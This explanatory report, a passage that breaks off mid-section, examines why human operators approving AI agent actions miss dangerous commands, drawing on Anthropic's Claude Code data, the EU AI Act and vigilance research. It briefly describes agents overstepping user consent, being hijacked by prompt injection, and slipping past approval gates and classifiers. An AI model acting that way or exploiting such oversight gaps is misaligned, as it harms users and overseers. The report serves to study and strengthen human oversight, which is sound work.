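# Operator fatigue and approval latency in human oversight of AI systems: what to measure over a full working shift

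## What a human approval of an AI action is meant to prevent

An AI agent is a language model that can use tools to run commands, change files, send messages and operate other software. Some of these actions do irreversible damage. Many agents therefore have an approval gate, where they must stop until a person approves or refuses their next action. This person, the operator, is either a user of the system or a reviewer paid to handle such requests.

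An approval step protects against harmful actions only to the extent that the operator reads the request and judges it well. People do this less reliably as they tire and as they get used to prompts that are nearly always harmless. Both problems are often called operator fatigue or approval fatigue, although they are different. Approval latency, the time from the system's request to the operator's decision, is one possible sign of these problems, and a computer can record it without asking the operator anything. An organisation that relies on approvals throughout an eight-hour shift needs to know whether operators still stop dangerous actions in the last hour, which it cannot learn from a log of approvals alone.

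### One request, from command to execution

In manual mode, Claude Code, the coding agent of the AI company Anthropic, asks the user for approval before it runs commands or modifies files. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an Anthropic engineering article from March 2026, describes several incidents from the company's internal log. In one, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a parallel line of work on a body of code, and it can exist on the user's machine, on a shared server, or on both. The agent listed the branches on the server, wrote a pattern to match the old ones, and issued a command to delete them.

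With a gate in place, the software around the model checks that command against a list of actions that need no permission before running it. The list includes reading files and searching text, because neither changes anything, and users can add rules of their own. A deletion on a shared server matches nothing on the list, so the software pauses the agent and shows the operator the command. If the operator approves, the command runs and the branches disappear for everyone who uses the server. If the operator refuses, the command does not run, and the agent has to find another way or ask what the user meant.

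The operator has to judge what the command does and whether anybody authorised it. The command plainly deletes things, but authorisation is harder to judge because the user may have been thinking only of the branches on their own machine. Anthropic met the same difficulty with the automated checker it built to stand in for the operator. In most of the failures its engineers examined, the checker had correctly identified the danger but misjudged whether the user's consent covered it.

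Even the first judgement can be harder than it looks. An agent may write a program to a file in one step and run the file in the next, so the second command is short and looks harmless. Anthropic instructs its checker to evaluate the program in such a case, and a human operator would have to open the file and do the same.

Anthropic gives four reasons why an agent might attempt something dangerous. It may be overeager and pursue the user's goal in ways the user would not allow, for instance by using a credential it happened to find. It may make an honest mistake about how far an action reaches, and treat a shared resource as a test copy. An outsider may have hijacked it through prompt injection, by hiding instructions in a web page or file that the agent reads. Or the model may be misaligned and pursue a goal of its own, which Anthropic said in March it had not seen in practice. Refusing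 the command works against all four, and the operator does not need to know which one is behind it. Overeager actions are probably the hardest to notice, because they look like sensible problem-solving taken one step too far.

### Users, queue reviewers and supervisors

A user who approves their own agent's actions knows what they asked for, which helps when the request is vague, like the one about branches. But the user is in the middle of a project, wants the result, and finds each approval prompt an interruption.

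A reviewer on shift works through a queue of requests from agents that serve other people. Reviewing is the whole job, so prompts don't interrupt other work, and the employer can set the hours, the training and the number of requests. But the reviewer does not know what the user intended and must reconstruct it from the record of the session. Anthropic's published figures concern users at their own machines, so applying them to a reviewer in the sixth hour of a shift requires further argument.

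A supervisor watches the agent run and interrupts when something looks wrong, with no gate where the agent must wait for approval. The agent therefore carries on if the supervisor stops paying attention, whereas it would halt at a gate if an operator ignored the approval request. An agent may have a working stop button but nobody watching it. In a consensus report on AI safety research from a meeting in Singapore, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) list interruptibility and human oversight as separate principles for managing the risks of agents.

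### Catches, misses and the approval rate

In this report, an action is dangerous if it would do harm that the user has not authorised. Each decision by the operator has one of four outcomes. Refusing a dangerous action is a catch, and approving one is a miss. Refusing a safe action is a false alarm, and approving one is the most common outcome. The catch rate is the share of dangerous actions shown to the operator that the operator refuses. The approval rate is the share of all prompts, safe and dangerous, that the operator approves.

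The counts below are invented. Three operators each see the same 1,000 prompts, of which 30 are dangerous. Operator A judges every prompt correctly. Operator B catches half of the dangerous actions. Operator C refuses 30 prompts at random without reading them, so about one refusal blocks a dangerous action.

| | Operator A | Operator B | Operator C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous actions refused (catches) | 30 | 15 | 1 |
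| Dangerous actions approved (misses) | 0 | 15 | 29 |
| Safe actions refused (false alarms) | 0 | 15 | 29 |
| Safe actions approved | 970 | 955 | 941 |
| Approval rate | 97% | 97% | 97% |
| Catch rate | 100% | 50% | 3% |

An approval rate of 97% therefore fits perfect review, mediocre review and no review. The algebra is short. Write p for the share of prompts that are dangerous, C for the catch rate and F for the share of safe actions that the operator refuses. Then

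approval rate = 1 − [p × C + (1 − p) × F].

A log of decisions gives only the left-hand side of the equation, leaving three unknowns on the right. The approval rate limits the possible catch rate only when dangerous actions outnumber refusals. If 10% of prompts were dangerous and the operator refused 3% of all prompts, the operator could have caught at most 30% of the dangerous actions. But if there were one dangerous action in 1,000 prompts and the operator refused 30, at least 29 of those refusals were of safe actions, and the log doesn't show whether the other was of the dangerous one.

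Calling some of those 29 "false alarms" is also slightly misleading, because users refuse commands for reasons unrelated to danger, such as a change of mind or a better idea. These refusals lower the approval rate and make an operator look more vigilant than they are.

### How people use the gate in Claude Code

An Anthropic article from March 2026 reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, August 2026) put the figure at 97%. Anthropic interprets the high rate as a sign that many users approve prompts by reflex. The rate alone is not enough to show this because, as Anthropic acknowledges, most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. The August article gives better evidence. Users reject an agent's proposed plans far more often than its commands, and in an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, most approved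 a plainly dangerous command.

It is unclear why the approval rate rose between March and August. Anthropic does not say whether the two figures cover comparable users, and newer models may propose fewer actions that deserve refusal. However, users have been adding rules that let routine commands run without a prompt. This should leave a riskier mix of actions for operators to review, and a careful operator would refuse a larger share of them.

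As of June 2026, Anthropic found that 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written an allow-rule for Bash, the shell the agent uses to run commands. Most of these rules are broad. Anthropic counts 5% who allow any shell command and another 43% who allow any command that starts an interpreter such as Python. The interpreter rule permits almost as much, because a Python program can delete a directory or send a file to a stranger. The share of users with a Bash rule was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks. At some point, 62% of users had bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for Bash, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks bypassed.

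The approval rate excludes actions that skip the approval gate, so an operator with a 97% approval rate may have seen only a small part of what the agent did.

Anthropic responded by taking most of these decisions away from users. From 14 August 2026, new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans start in auto mode unless the user has chosen another default. In this mode, Claude Code suspends broad allow-rules, and a classifier (a second AI model) checks any action that a narrower rule doesn't already allow. The classifier blocks actions that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's environment. After a block, the agent usually looks for a safer route or asks the user. Manual approval returns after three blocks in a row or twenty in one session. In a 22 October update, Anthropic announced the same default for most of its other Claude apps.

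The classifier makes both kinds of error too. In tests that Anthropic reported in March, it let through 17% of 52 real overeager actions, a very small sample, and blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary ones. The August article reports that, among sessions Anthropic's safety systems had flagged in May and June, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. "Serious" here means damage on the level of deleting rows from a live database. The gap suggests that auto mode may be safer, but users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have done different kinds of work. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so they cannot give the rate of harm across all sessions.

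People still approve some AI actions. When Anthropic announced the change, it left auto mode optional for its Enterprise plan and for customers who use Claude Code through its API, though it planned to switch them later. It also still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. Operators at companies that follow this advice will see fewer prompts, but each problem they miss will do more harm.

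Experienced users had been moving away from approving each action before the default changed. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) tracked this shift in Claude Code. Users with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, on about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. A turn is one stretch of work from when the agent starts until it stops. Anthropic interprets both trends as a change of strategy, from approving each step to watching and stepping in.

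That reading is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than it first appears. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* concluded that experienced users grant more freedom without intervening much more often, and 91% of their turns run without an interruption. The reasons for interrupting matter more. In Anthropic's sample, 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, and 17% came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Stopping a dangerous action does not appear among the common reasons, so neither the interruption rate nor the approval rate measures how often users catch one. Anthropic also concedes that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input anyway, and that the product's settings at the time pushed newcomers towards step-by-step approval.

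The same study covered nearly a million actions by agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models. People were involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. Overall, 73% of actions appeared to have a person in the loop, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. A Claude model classified the actions and sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so Anthropic treats the figures for human involvement as upper bounds. Based on the study, Anthropic advises lawmakers that requiring people to approve every action would "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits".

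### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act does not contain such a rule. Its Article 14 covers high-risk AI systems. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, summarises this legal category as including systems in fields such as biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services. Much of what a coding agent does would fall outside those fields.

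The European Commission's *Article 14* page carries the text as it stood on 27 July 2026. Providers must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The purpose of the oversight is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, in particular those that persist after the Act's other safeguards have done their work. The measures must match the system's risks, its autonomy and its context. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the provider must enable the people in charge of oversight to do the following:

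- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system's output automatically or too much
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or halt the system safely with a stop button or something similar.

A stricter rule applies to remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it, although the law can lift this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum. Deployers, the organisations that use a system, must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page.

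The duties for high-risk systems do not bind anyone yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which both institutions signed on 8 July, postponed them. In the final text from the Council of the EU (2026), Article 14 applies from 2 December 2027 to systems in the listed fields and from 2 August 2028 to systems covered by EU product-safety law. Systems on the market before those dates are mostly exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Where public authorities are the intended users, providers and deployers have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

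Article 14 sets no minimum catch rate, no limit on prompts per hour and no maximum length of shift. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that it remains difficult to define when oversight is truly effective, or when an overseer has recognised their own automation bias. The duty of awareness is also an odd one to enforce, since an operator can know about automation bias and still approve the next prompt unread. The legal analysis *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act, by placing this duty on providers, does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. For an approval gate, that context includes how many prompts the operator has already answered and how long they have been working.

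## Tiredness, habit and overtrust as separate causes of worse approval

Partway through a coding session, Anthropic's paid testers saw a dangerous command in place of an ordinary permission prompt. They refused it 13.6% of the time overall, but the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts. Fatigue could explain the drop, but so could habit or overtrust, because by the fiftieth prompt the testers had also seen the same box dozens of times and watched the agent behave well throughout.

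Four causes can make an operator's approval decisions worse over a shift. Time on task is how long the operator has worked without a break, and attention tends to weaken as this time increases. Sleepiness comes from lost sleep or from working when the body expects to be asleep. Habituation means responding less to a prompt that keeps recurring without consequence. Overtrust means checking a system less than its real error rate warrants. People are also more likely to miss a danger when dangers are rare, even if they are well rested and have just started work.

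Even early on, testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands, before much tiredness or habit could have built up within the session. This may be partly because they were working in a test environment rather than on their own code, so they had little to lose. Anthropic does not report whether it chose the position of the dangerous prompt at random. If it did not, the people who saw the command late may have differed from the others from the start.

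### Time on task

In 1943 the British air force commissioned the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why its radar operators were missing German submarines. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) describes the test he built. A thin line moved round a plain white background like the hand of a clock, and the observer had to report its rare double jumps. Over a two-hour watch, detections fell steeply in the first half hour and more slowly after that, a decline psychologists call the vigilance decrement.

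Mackworth also found that a half-hour break, a telephone call or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline, while urging people to be especially attentive had no effect (Klein and Feltmate, 2025, *The vigilance decrement*). The effect of the telephone call is hard to explain if the observers were simply worn out, because answering a call gives little rest.

Psychologists still disagree about why attention declines. One explanation, the exhaustion account, is that watching for a rare signal is hard work that uses up a limited supply of attention faster than the observer can renew it. Several studies support this by finding a steeper decline on harder tasks. Another explanation, the underload account, is that the work is so dull that people start doing it mindlessly. This is supported by some experiments in which people did worse on an undemanding task than on two tasks at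 once.

A third account attributes the decline in vigilance to mind-wandering. People report more unrelated thoughts the longer a task lasts, and on this view they have as much attention as before but less control over it. The fourth account attributes the decline to motivation. It holds that people keep weighing what they gain from a task against what else they could be doing, mostly without noticing, and that the balance shifts as the task goes on. Rewards improve performance in vigilance tasks, although Hemmerich and colleagues report that the improvement is brief.

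These accounts imply contradictory remedies for an employer. Exhausted reviewers need fewer or easier prompts, while bored reviewers need more variety and perhaps more to do. One experiment found a decline under both low and high mental load but none at a level in between. That result would reconcile the two accounts, but other work has not always reproduced it. Klein and Feltmate expect that no single explanation will be sufficient. Each accounts for some of the data, and several causes probably operate at once.

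Researchers also disagree about what declines. Operators could lose sensitivity, the ability to tell dangerous actions from safe ones, or their criterion could become stricter, so that they need more evidence of danger before they refuse. Klein and Feltmate find broad agreement that the criterion becomes stricter during a watch, but the loss of sensitivity is more contested. A meta-analysis of 42 studies published between 1980 and 1992 found that sensitivity fell in the vast majority of the 138 conditions it covered. Critics replied that observers in many vigilance tasks raise hardly any false alarms even at the start. When the criterion becomes stricter, catches fall but false alarms can barely fall any further, so the usual calculation shows a loss of sensitivity that may not be real. Some observers may also stop looking at the display for a while, which is neither a loss of sensitivity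 nor a change of criterion.

The dispute matters for approvals because an employer may be able to shift an operator's criterion by changing instructions or incentives, but an operator who can no longer tell a safe command from a dangerous one has to stop and rest.

Mackworth's smooth curve is also an average. Hemmerich and colleagues note that individual records rarely follow it, so a reviewer's worst half hour may come at any point. Field studies of decision fatigue track reviewers through real working days, so they are a better guide to what happens after the second hour.

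### Lost sleep and the hour of the day

An operator can be sleepy at the first prompt of a shift. Klein and Feltmate report that even a three-minute simple reaction-time test detects the effects of partial sleep loss, and three minutes is too short for time on task to affect the results much.

Alertness also rises and falls over the day. Hemmerich and colleagues note that people can do worse outside the hours that suit them, and that the effect is stronger in evening types. Lost sleep also makes the vigilance decrement worse, particularly when the task is demanding. These effects are hard to separate from time on task in a shift log. The sixth hour of a shift that starts at 10 p.m. begins at 3 a.m., so a fall in the catch rate then could come from the hours already worked or from the time of night.

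Chong and Baldwin (2021), in *The Origins of Passive, Active, and Sleep-Related Fatigue*, distinguish between fatigue from having too little to do, fatigue from sustained effort, and sleepiness. Their explanation of fatigue from sustained effort, however, makes it similar to sleepiness. They doubt that attention runs out like fuel, because the brain uses about as much energy at rest as during demanding mental work. They suggest that waking activity strengthens connections between neurons, and that this load accumulates until sleep reduces it. If they are right, a short break will not clear it. But part of the decline must be reversible more quickly, since a telephone call revived Mackworth's observers.

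### Habituation to harmless prompts

Most early research on warnings tested people in a single session, but *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) followed people for longer. In its first experiment, 15 volunteers lay in a brain scanner for about half an hour a day on five consecutive days while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. Each day they saw 260 images for three seconds each. Some were security warnings that never changed, some were warnings that looked different each time, and the rest were pictures of ordinary software.

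Twenty of the software pictures were new each day. A volunteer who was only getting tired would respond less to everything, including the new pictures, so the researchers could separate habituation from fatigue by comparing responses to repeated and new images. The volunteers' eyes rested on fewer points of a warning each time it reappeared, and the decline continued from day to day. Attention only partly recovered overnight, and the brain scans showed no significant recovery on the fifth day. Warnings whose appearance changed held attention better.

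The second experiment measured what people did. For three working weeks, 102 students installed and ranked three apps a day from an online store, without knowing that the researchers ran it. Before each installation, the store listed the app's permissions. The students had instructions to reject any app whose list included one of four permissions, such as deleting their photos or recording from the microphone at any time, and they had passed a quiz on those four. At the start they rejected 87% of these apps. By the end, students who always saw the same style of warning rejected 55%, and those whose warnings kept changing in appearance rejected 76%.

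The experiment is strong evidence for habituation because it leaves little room for the other causes. The students saw fewer than five warnings a day on average, so the warnings can hardly have tired them. Risky requests made up 2,695 of the 7,248 warnings, about 37%, so danger was not rare. The students may also have learned that nothing bad happened when they broke the rule, which is closer to overtrust. That may well explain some of the decline, since even the group with changing warnings slipped by 11 percentage points. But both groups had the same opportunity to learn this and only the look of the warnings differed, so the 21-point gap at the end is hard to explain except by habituation.

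Time away helped here too. The odds that a student rejected a risky app were about twice as high after a day or more without warnings, although this estimate is imprecise.

Habituation can also spread from one kind of message to another. *The Fog of Warnings*, which reports two field experiments and a brain-scanning study, found that people who get used to harmless notifications also respond less to security warnings. This may happen even when they can consciously tell the two apart. The effect was smaller when the warnings looked different or required a different kind of response. This may help to explain why Anthropic's testers did so badly early on, since they had presumably been dismissing dialog boxes for years.

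People habituate especially easily to approval prompts because harmless and disastrous commands appear in the same box with the same buttons. In Anthropic's experiment, only the text of the prompt changed. Vance and colleagues cite an earlier online study with a similar design, in which people clicked through a rapid series of dialogs before the content of the message changed, and only 14% noticed the change immediately.

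### Overtrust in a system that is usually right

Habituation is a reaction to the approval prompt, while overtrust is a belief about the agent behind it. Suppose an employer replaces a reliable agent with an untested one and tells the operators, but doesn't change the prompt. Operators who had relied on the old agent's record would probably start reading more carefully, but those who had stopped paying attention to the prompt would probably carry on as before.

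*Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2017) describes the classic experiment on overtrust, from 1993. Raja Parasuraman and his co-workers gave non-pilots a simulated flight with three jobs: keeping the aircraft on course, managing fuel and watching the engine for faults. When the participants did all three by hand, they detected over 70% of the engine faults. Their detection rate fell substantially when an automatic system watched the engine and they only had to notice its failures while doing the other two jobs, but it did not fall when watching the system was their only job.

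*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review by Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, concludes that complacency, their word for overtrust, occurs when people have several tasks and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. On this account, operators check the automated system less because their attention is more useful elsewhere, and the system's reliability gives them a reason to shift it.

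A user approving their own agent's actions is in this position, as Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026). A reviewer working through a queue has only one job, so the 1993 result suggests they should be less prone to overtrust. This may not hold in a long queue, where every prompt competes for attention with the ones waiting behind it.

One known remedy for the decline in monitoring is to have operators occasionally do the automated task themselves. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* presents a computer model of how people monitor automation, which reproduces both the decline and the effect of this remedy. For approvals, a rough equivalent would be to have reviewers occasionally do by hand the work they normally approve.

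### Why people miss rare dangers

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, showed that people are more likely to miss targets that rarely appear. Participants missed 7% of targets when a target appeared in half of the images and 30% when one appeared in 1% of them, according to the summary in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Training does not remove the effect. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* notes that it also occurs in radiologists and airport security officers.

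People miss rare targets partly because they adapt sensibly to what they expect to find. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, notes that rarity usually reduces both catches and false alarms, which suggests that people demand more evidence before reporting a target and give up the search sooner.

Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, put the share of targets in cancer screening and airport baggage checks well below 1%. The equivalent figure for approval gates is unknown, but very few of the agent actions in Anthropic's February study appeared irreversible, so dangerous ones are probably rare too. Any particular kind of danger is rarer still, which seems to matter separately. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players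 looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. Players spotted items that appeared more than 1% of the time in 92% of cases, but the rarest, which appeared less than 0.15% of the time, in only 27%. An operator who reliably stops deletions may therefore still miss an unusual way of sending a password to a stranger.

The rarity of signals may also explain some of the decline that looks like tiredness. Klein and Feltmate describe a theory that observers adjust how often they report a signal until it matches how often signals occur. New observers at first expect too many signals, then learn how rare they are and report fewer. An analysis of 30 published studies supported this as a major contributor to the vigilance decrement. It cannot be the whole explanation, because breaks help, and a break should not make people forget how rare the signals are.

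All of these search experiments used pictures. The results probably apply better to long scripts, where the dangerous line is one of hundreds, than to one-line commands, because an operator can hardly give up halfway through reading a single line.

### What would tell the causes apart

Each cause, acting alone, should respond differently to a change in the operator's circumstances. The table gives the expected effect on the catch rate.

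| Cause | After a short break | After a night's sleep | After a redesign of the prompt | After a recently caught danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time on task | Large recovery | Full recovery | Brief improvement at most | Brief improvement |
| Sleepiness | Little or brief recovery | Recovery, if the sleep was long enough | Little change | Brief improvement |
| Habituation | Slight recovery | Partial recovery | Clear improvement that fades as the new look becomes familiar | Some improvement, because a prompt has finally mattered |
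| Overtrust | No change | No change | No change | Clear improvement, mainly for the agent involved |
| Rarity of danger | No change | No change | No change | More catches, but also more false alarms |

Some of these entries rest on experiments and others on reasoning. Mackworth's work supports the recovery from time on task after a break, and Vance and colleagues tested habituation overnight and with a changing design. For rarity, *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes an earlier series in which researchers tried seven ways to help people find rare targets, including slowing them down and having them search in pairs. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and false alarms rose too. Catching a single danger provides much less exposure than a burst, so its effect may be small. The entries for overtrust after rest follow from its definition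 as a belief about an agent, which should survive a night's sleep.

Redesigning the prompt is probably the most informative change, because only habituation should respond strongly to it. Catching a dangerous request is the least informative, because it wakes up a sleepy operator, interrupts a run of harmless prompts and lowers trust in the agent all at once. To separate overtrust from the effect of danger being rare, an employer could compare agents after a catch. An operator who had trusted one agent too much should become stricter mainly with that agent, whereas one who now expects more danger in general should refuse more requests from all of them.

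### A prompt approved in one second

Suppose an operator approves the 200th prompt of a shift one second after it appears. Whether this is a problem depends first on what the operator approved. If it was a rerun of a set of tests that the operator had already approved 40 times, one second is long enough to recognise it, and nothing has gone wrong. If it was a command to delete old branches on a shared server, hardly anyone could work out in one second whether the user had authorised it, so the operator did not really review the command, even if the deletion turns out to be harmless.

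A quick approval is evidence against tiredness as the cause. Klein and Feltmate cite several experiments in which observers responded more slowly as a watch went on. Sleepy people also respond more slowly, and sometimes fail to respond for a long moment. Such a lapse does less harm at an approval gate than it did in Mackworth's test, where observers missed a signal by doing nothing. An agent at a gate waits until somebody answers, so the operator has to press the approval button to let a dangerous action through.

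A closer laboratory match is a task in which digits appear at a steady pace and the participant presses a key for every digit except one, such as 3. The typical mistake is pressing for the 3. Klein and Feltmate cite recent work linking such errors to being too ready to press. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes something similar in searches for rare targets, where people can get into the habit of answering "not there" and start to answer too quickly. People can catch such mistakes when experimenters let them take back their last answer, but taking back an approval is little help if the command has already run.

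The one-second approval therefore fits habituation, overtrust or rarity better than it fits simple tiredness. But tiredness could still contribute indirectly. Reading a command takes effort and pressing a button takes almost none, so a tired operator may stop reading commands but keep approving them. The motivational account of declining attention predicts this late in a shift.

A single one-second approval doesn't show whether the operator was tired, acting out of habit or trusting the system too much. Comparing it with the operator's earlier approvals is more useful. If they also spent one second on a comparable command at the start of the shift, the hours worked since then don't explain the speed. If the earlier approval took 20 seconds, something changed during the shift, and testing a break or a redesigned prompt would help to show what.

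### Why users refuse plans but approve commands

Claude Code can present a plan for the user to approve before it starts work. Anthropic found that users reject 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of requests for permission to take a single action. The rejected plans suggest that users can still evaluate a request and refuse it, so tiredness alone probably doesn't explain why they reject so few single actions. Habituation fits the difference quite well, because plans appear less often than commands and each one reads differently.

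The thirteenfold gap is weaker evidence than it looks. A plan usually comes before the commands that carry it out, when the user is fresher, so tiredness could explain some of the difference. More importantly, people refuse plans over matters of taste, such as wanting a smaller change or a different tool, and a routine command gives them much less to object to.

Some users may also be reviewing the plan instead of the commands. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. A developer who thinks this way checks the plan carefully once, then approves each command as part of what was already agreed. This is a reasonable way to save effort as long as the agent keeps to the plan. It fails when the agent goes beyond its task or follows instructions hidden in a web page, because the plan did not mention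 those actions.

A better test would show two groups of users the same dangerous deletion at the same point in a session, as part of a plan for one group and as a single command for the other. If the first group caught it much more often, the form of the request would be causing the misses. If both groups missed it, the 39% would mostly reflect preference.

### When it is rational to check less

An operator who has approved 500 harmless commands has some reason to read the next one less carefully. Reading takes time, and if the agent is nearly always right, most of that time achieves nothing. Whether careful reading is worthwhile depends on four quantities. As before, p is the share of prompts that are dangerous. Let G be the amount by which careful reading raises the chance of catching a dangerous action, L the loss if the operator misses one, and k the cost of reading one prompt carefully.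 Then careful reading pays when

p × G × L > k.

Suppose one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous, and careful reading raises the chance of catching it from 10% to 80%, so G is 0.7. If the operator earns $60 an hour and careful reading takes 30 seconds, each reading costs 50 cents and is worthwhile only if a miss would cost more than about $714. If an hour's work would repair the damage, the operator is right to approve the prompt with barely a glance. But if a miss would destroy a database worth $100,000, each careful reading saves $70 on average, or 140 times its cost.

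So rare mistakes justify less checking only when they do little harm. An operator who checks very little overtrusts the agent only if the agent's error rate and the possible loss justify more checking.

People respond to higher stakes. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that rewards reduce the effect of rarity, and *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* finds that motivation does too. Hemmerich and colleagues mention a study that found no loss of sensitivity over time in mammogram reading, where a miss can be fatal. But radiologists and security officers still miss more targets when targets are rare, even though they know how serious a miss can be.

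The calculation also assumes that the operator knows p and L. A miss may not be discovered for months, if ever, and until then an operator who approves everything notices no more problems than one who reads everything. The operator who saves 30 seconds often doesn't bear the loss of the database, either. And p can change, because an attacker who knows that operators approve routine-looking commands can make a harmful command look routine.

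A more defensible policy is to read selectively, glancing at requests to list files and carefully reading requests to delete them. This saves most of the time and keeps most of the protection, but it relies on the operator noticing which requests are deletions, and habituation makes that harder.

### Whether oversight wears down the overseer's skill

Selective reading also depends on knowing what a dangerous command looks like. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue that people lose this knowledge by working with AI systems, and that "oversight degrades the overseer". In their view, reliable oversight needs critical judgement, vigilance and expertise in the work itself, and extended use of AI erodes all three.

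The argument goes back to 1983, when the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an irony of automation. The more a system does by itself, the less practice its operator gets, so the operator is least prepared to step in when it matters. Mitchell and colleagues add recent studies of AI users that report lost skills, weaker critical thinking and too much reliance on AI output. They also cite initial evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model.

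Their paper is a position paper, and the claim goes further than this evidence. Writing an essay with a language model differs from deciding whether to approve a command, and someone who reviews hundreds of commands a week may well get better at reading them. To show that oversight itself causes loss of skill, researchers would have to follow operators for months and test how many dangerous actions they catch. Loss of skill also takes effect more slowly than the causes in the table. A break, a good night's sleep or a new prompt design would not restore lost skill, so an employer who tried all three without success would have some reason to suspect this cause.

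Mitchell and colleagues also warn of a feedback loop. Developers commonly train models on human feedback, and if they include operators' approvals, careless ones could teach later models that the approved actions were acceptable. Their remedies include rotating overseers and preserving their skill in the underlying work. Preserving that skill would be harder for reviewers in a queue, whose whole job is approving what agents do.

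## What happens to reviewers over real working shifts

In field studies, professional reviewers tend to get faster and raise fewer alarms as a session goes on, but they don't reliably miss more dangers. Unlike Mackworth's observers, who watched a clock hand in a laboratory and faced no consequences for a miss, these reviewers know the work well, face real consequences, and can often look at each item for as long as they need.

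In *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024) found 608 studies of the vigilance decrement in the medical database Medline, but only four tested it in real work. Two concerned radar. A British report from 1944 found that radar crews detected fewer submarines after 30 minutes and fewer aircraft after 45, though it gave little detail about its methods. A later study mixed simulated data into live air traffic for 16 radar staff and found no decline. The other two followed airport screeners and mammogram readers, whose work is closer to approving an agent's actions because they judge one item after another.

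### Airport screeners and the pace of work

European rules limit security officers to 20 minutes of continuous X-ray baggage inspection, followed by a ten-minute break or a change of task. The limit is probably based on laboratory research on vigilance, since it isn't based on any study of baggage screening. In *Time on task and task load in visual inspection*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2023) tested longer sessions at an international airport over four months. They randomly assigned screeners to sessions of up to 60 minutes or about 20 minutes, and analysed 22 screeners from the first group and 19 from the second. The X-ray system sometimes inserted a picture of a prohibited item into the image of a real bag, so the researchers knew what the screeners should have caught.

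The two groups had almost the same catch rate, 85.5% with long sessions and 85.7% with short ones. However, the long-session ("60-minute") group worked for only 35 minutes at a time on average, which makes the comparison less informative. Within the long sessions, the catch rate clearly declined over time only when screeners were getting through images quickly. The statistical model implies that, at a pace one standard deviation above the average, each further standard deviation of time on task cut the odds of a catch by about 19%. At an average pace, the estimated cut was about 7%, which could have been due to chance. At every pace, screeners decided faster and sent fewer bags for a manual search as the session went on.

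An earlier airport study by Meuter and Lacherez (2016), which is not included in the count of four, found the same pattern. Buser and colleagues report that among its screeners who handled more than 5.4 images a minute, the share of threats caught fell from 94% to 92% after 20 minutes and to 87% after 30. The share missed more than doubled, from 6% to 13%. Screeners who worked more slowly showed no decline.

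Neither study assigned the pace of work at random. Busy periods may bring different passengers with different bags. Screeners who decide hastily also get through more images per minute, so a fast pace could be partly a result of careless work as well as a cause of it. Buser and colleagues adjusted for the time of day and for differences between screeners, which should reduce this problem. Their estimates for the last part of the hour are also imprecise, because each session contained only five or six inserted items on average.

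Screeners in the long-session group could stop whenever they felt tired, so the data for the later minutes may come mainly from people who still felt alert. This probably did not distort the result much, since screeners recorded stopping for reasons of their own in only 129 of 1,170 sessions. But an employer who made everyone continue for an hour could see a larger decline. Afterwards, members of this group said on average that continuing became difficult after about 39 minutes and that the best session length was about 32 minutes.

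### Mammogram readers over 200 cases

In the English breast-screening programme, two experts separately examine each woman's mammograms and decide whether to recall her for further tests. They read the cases in batches of 30 to 50, typically without a break, according to *Changing case Order to Optimise patterns of Performance in mammography Screening (CO-OPS)*, the protocol for a large trial. Both readers normally went through a batch in the same order, so any fading attention would affect the same women's cases. In the trial, the second reader worked through the batch in reverse. This did not help, an early sign that attention might not fade much.

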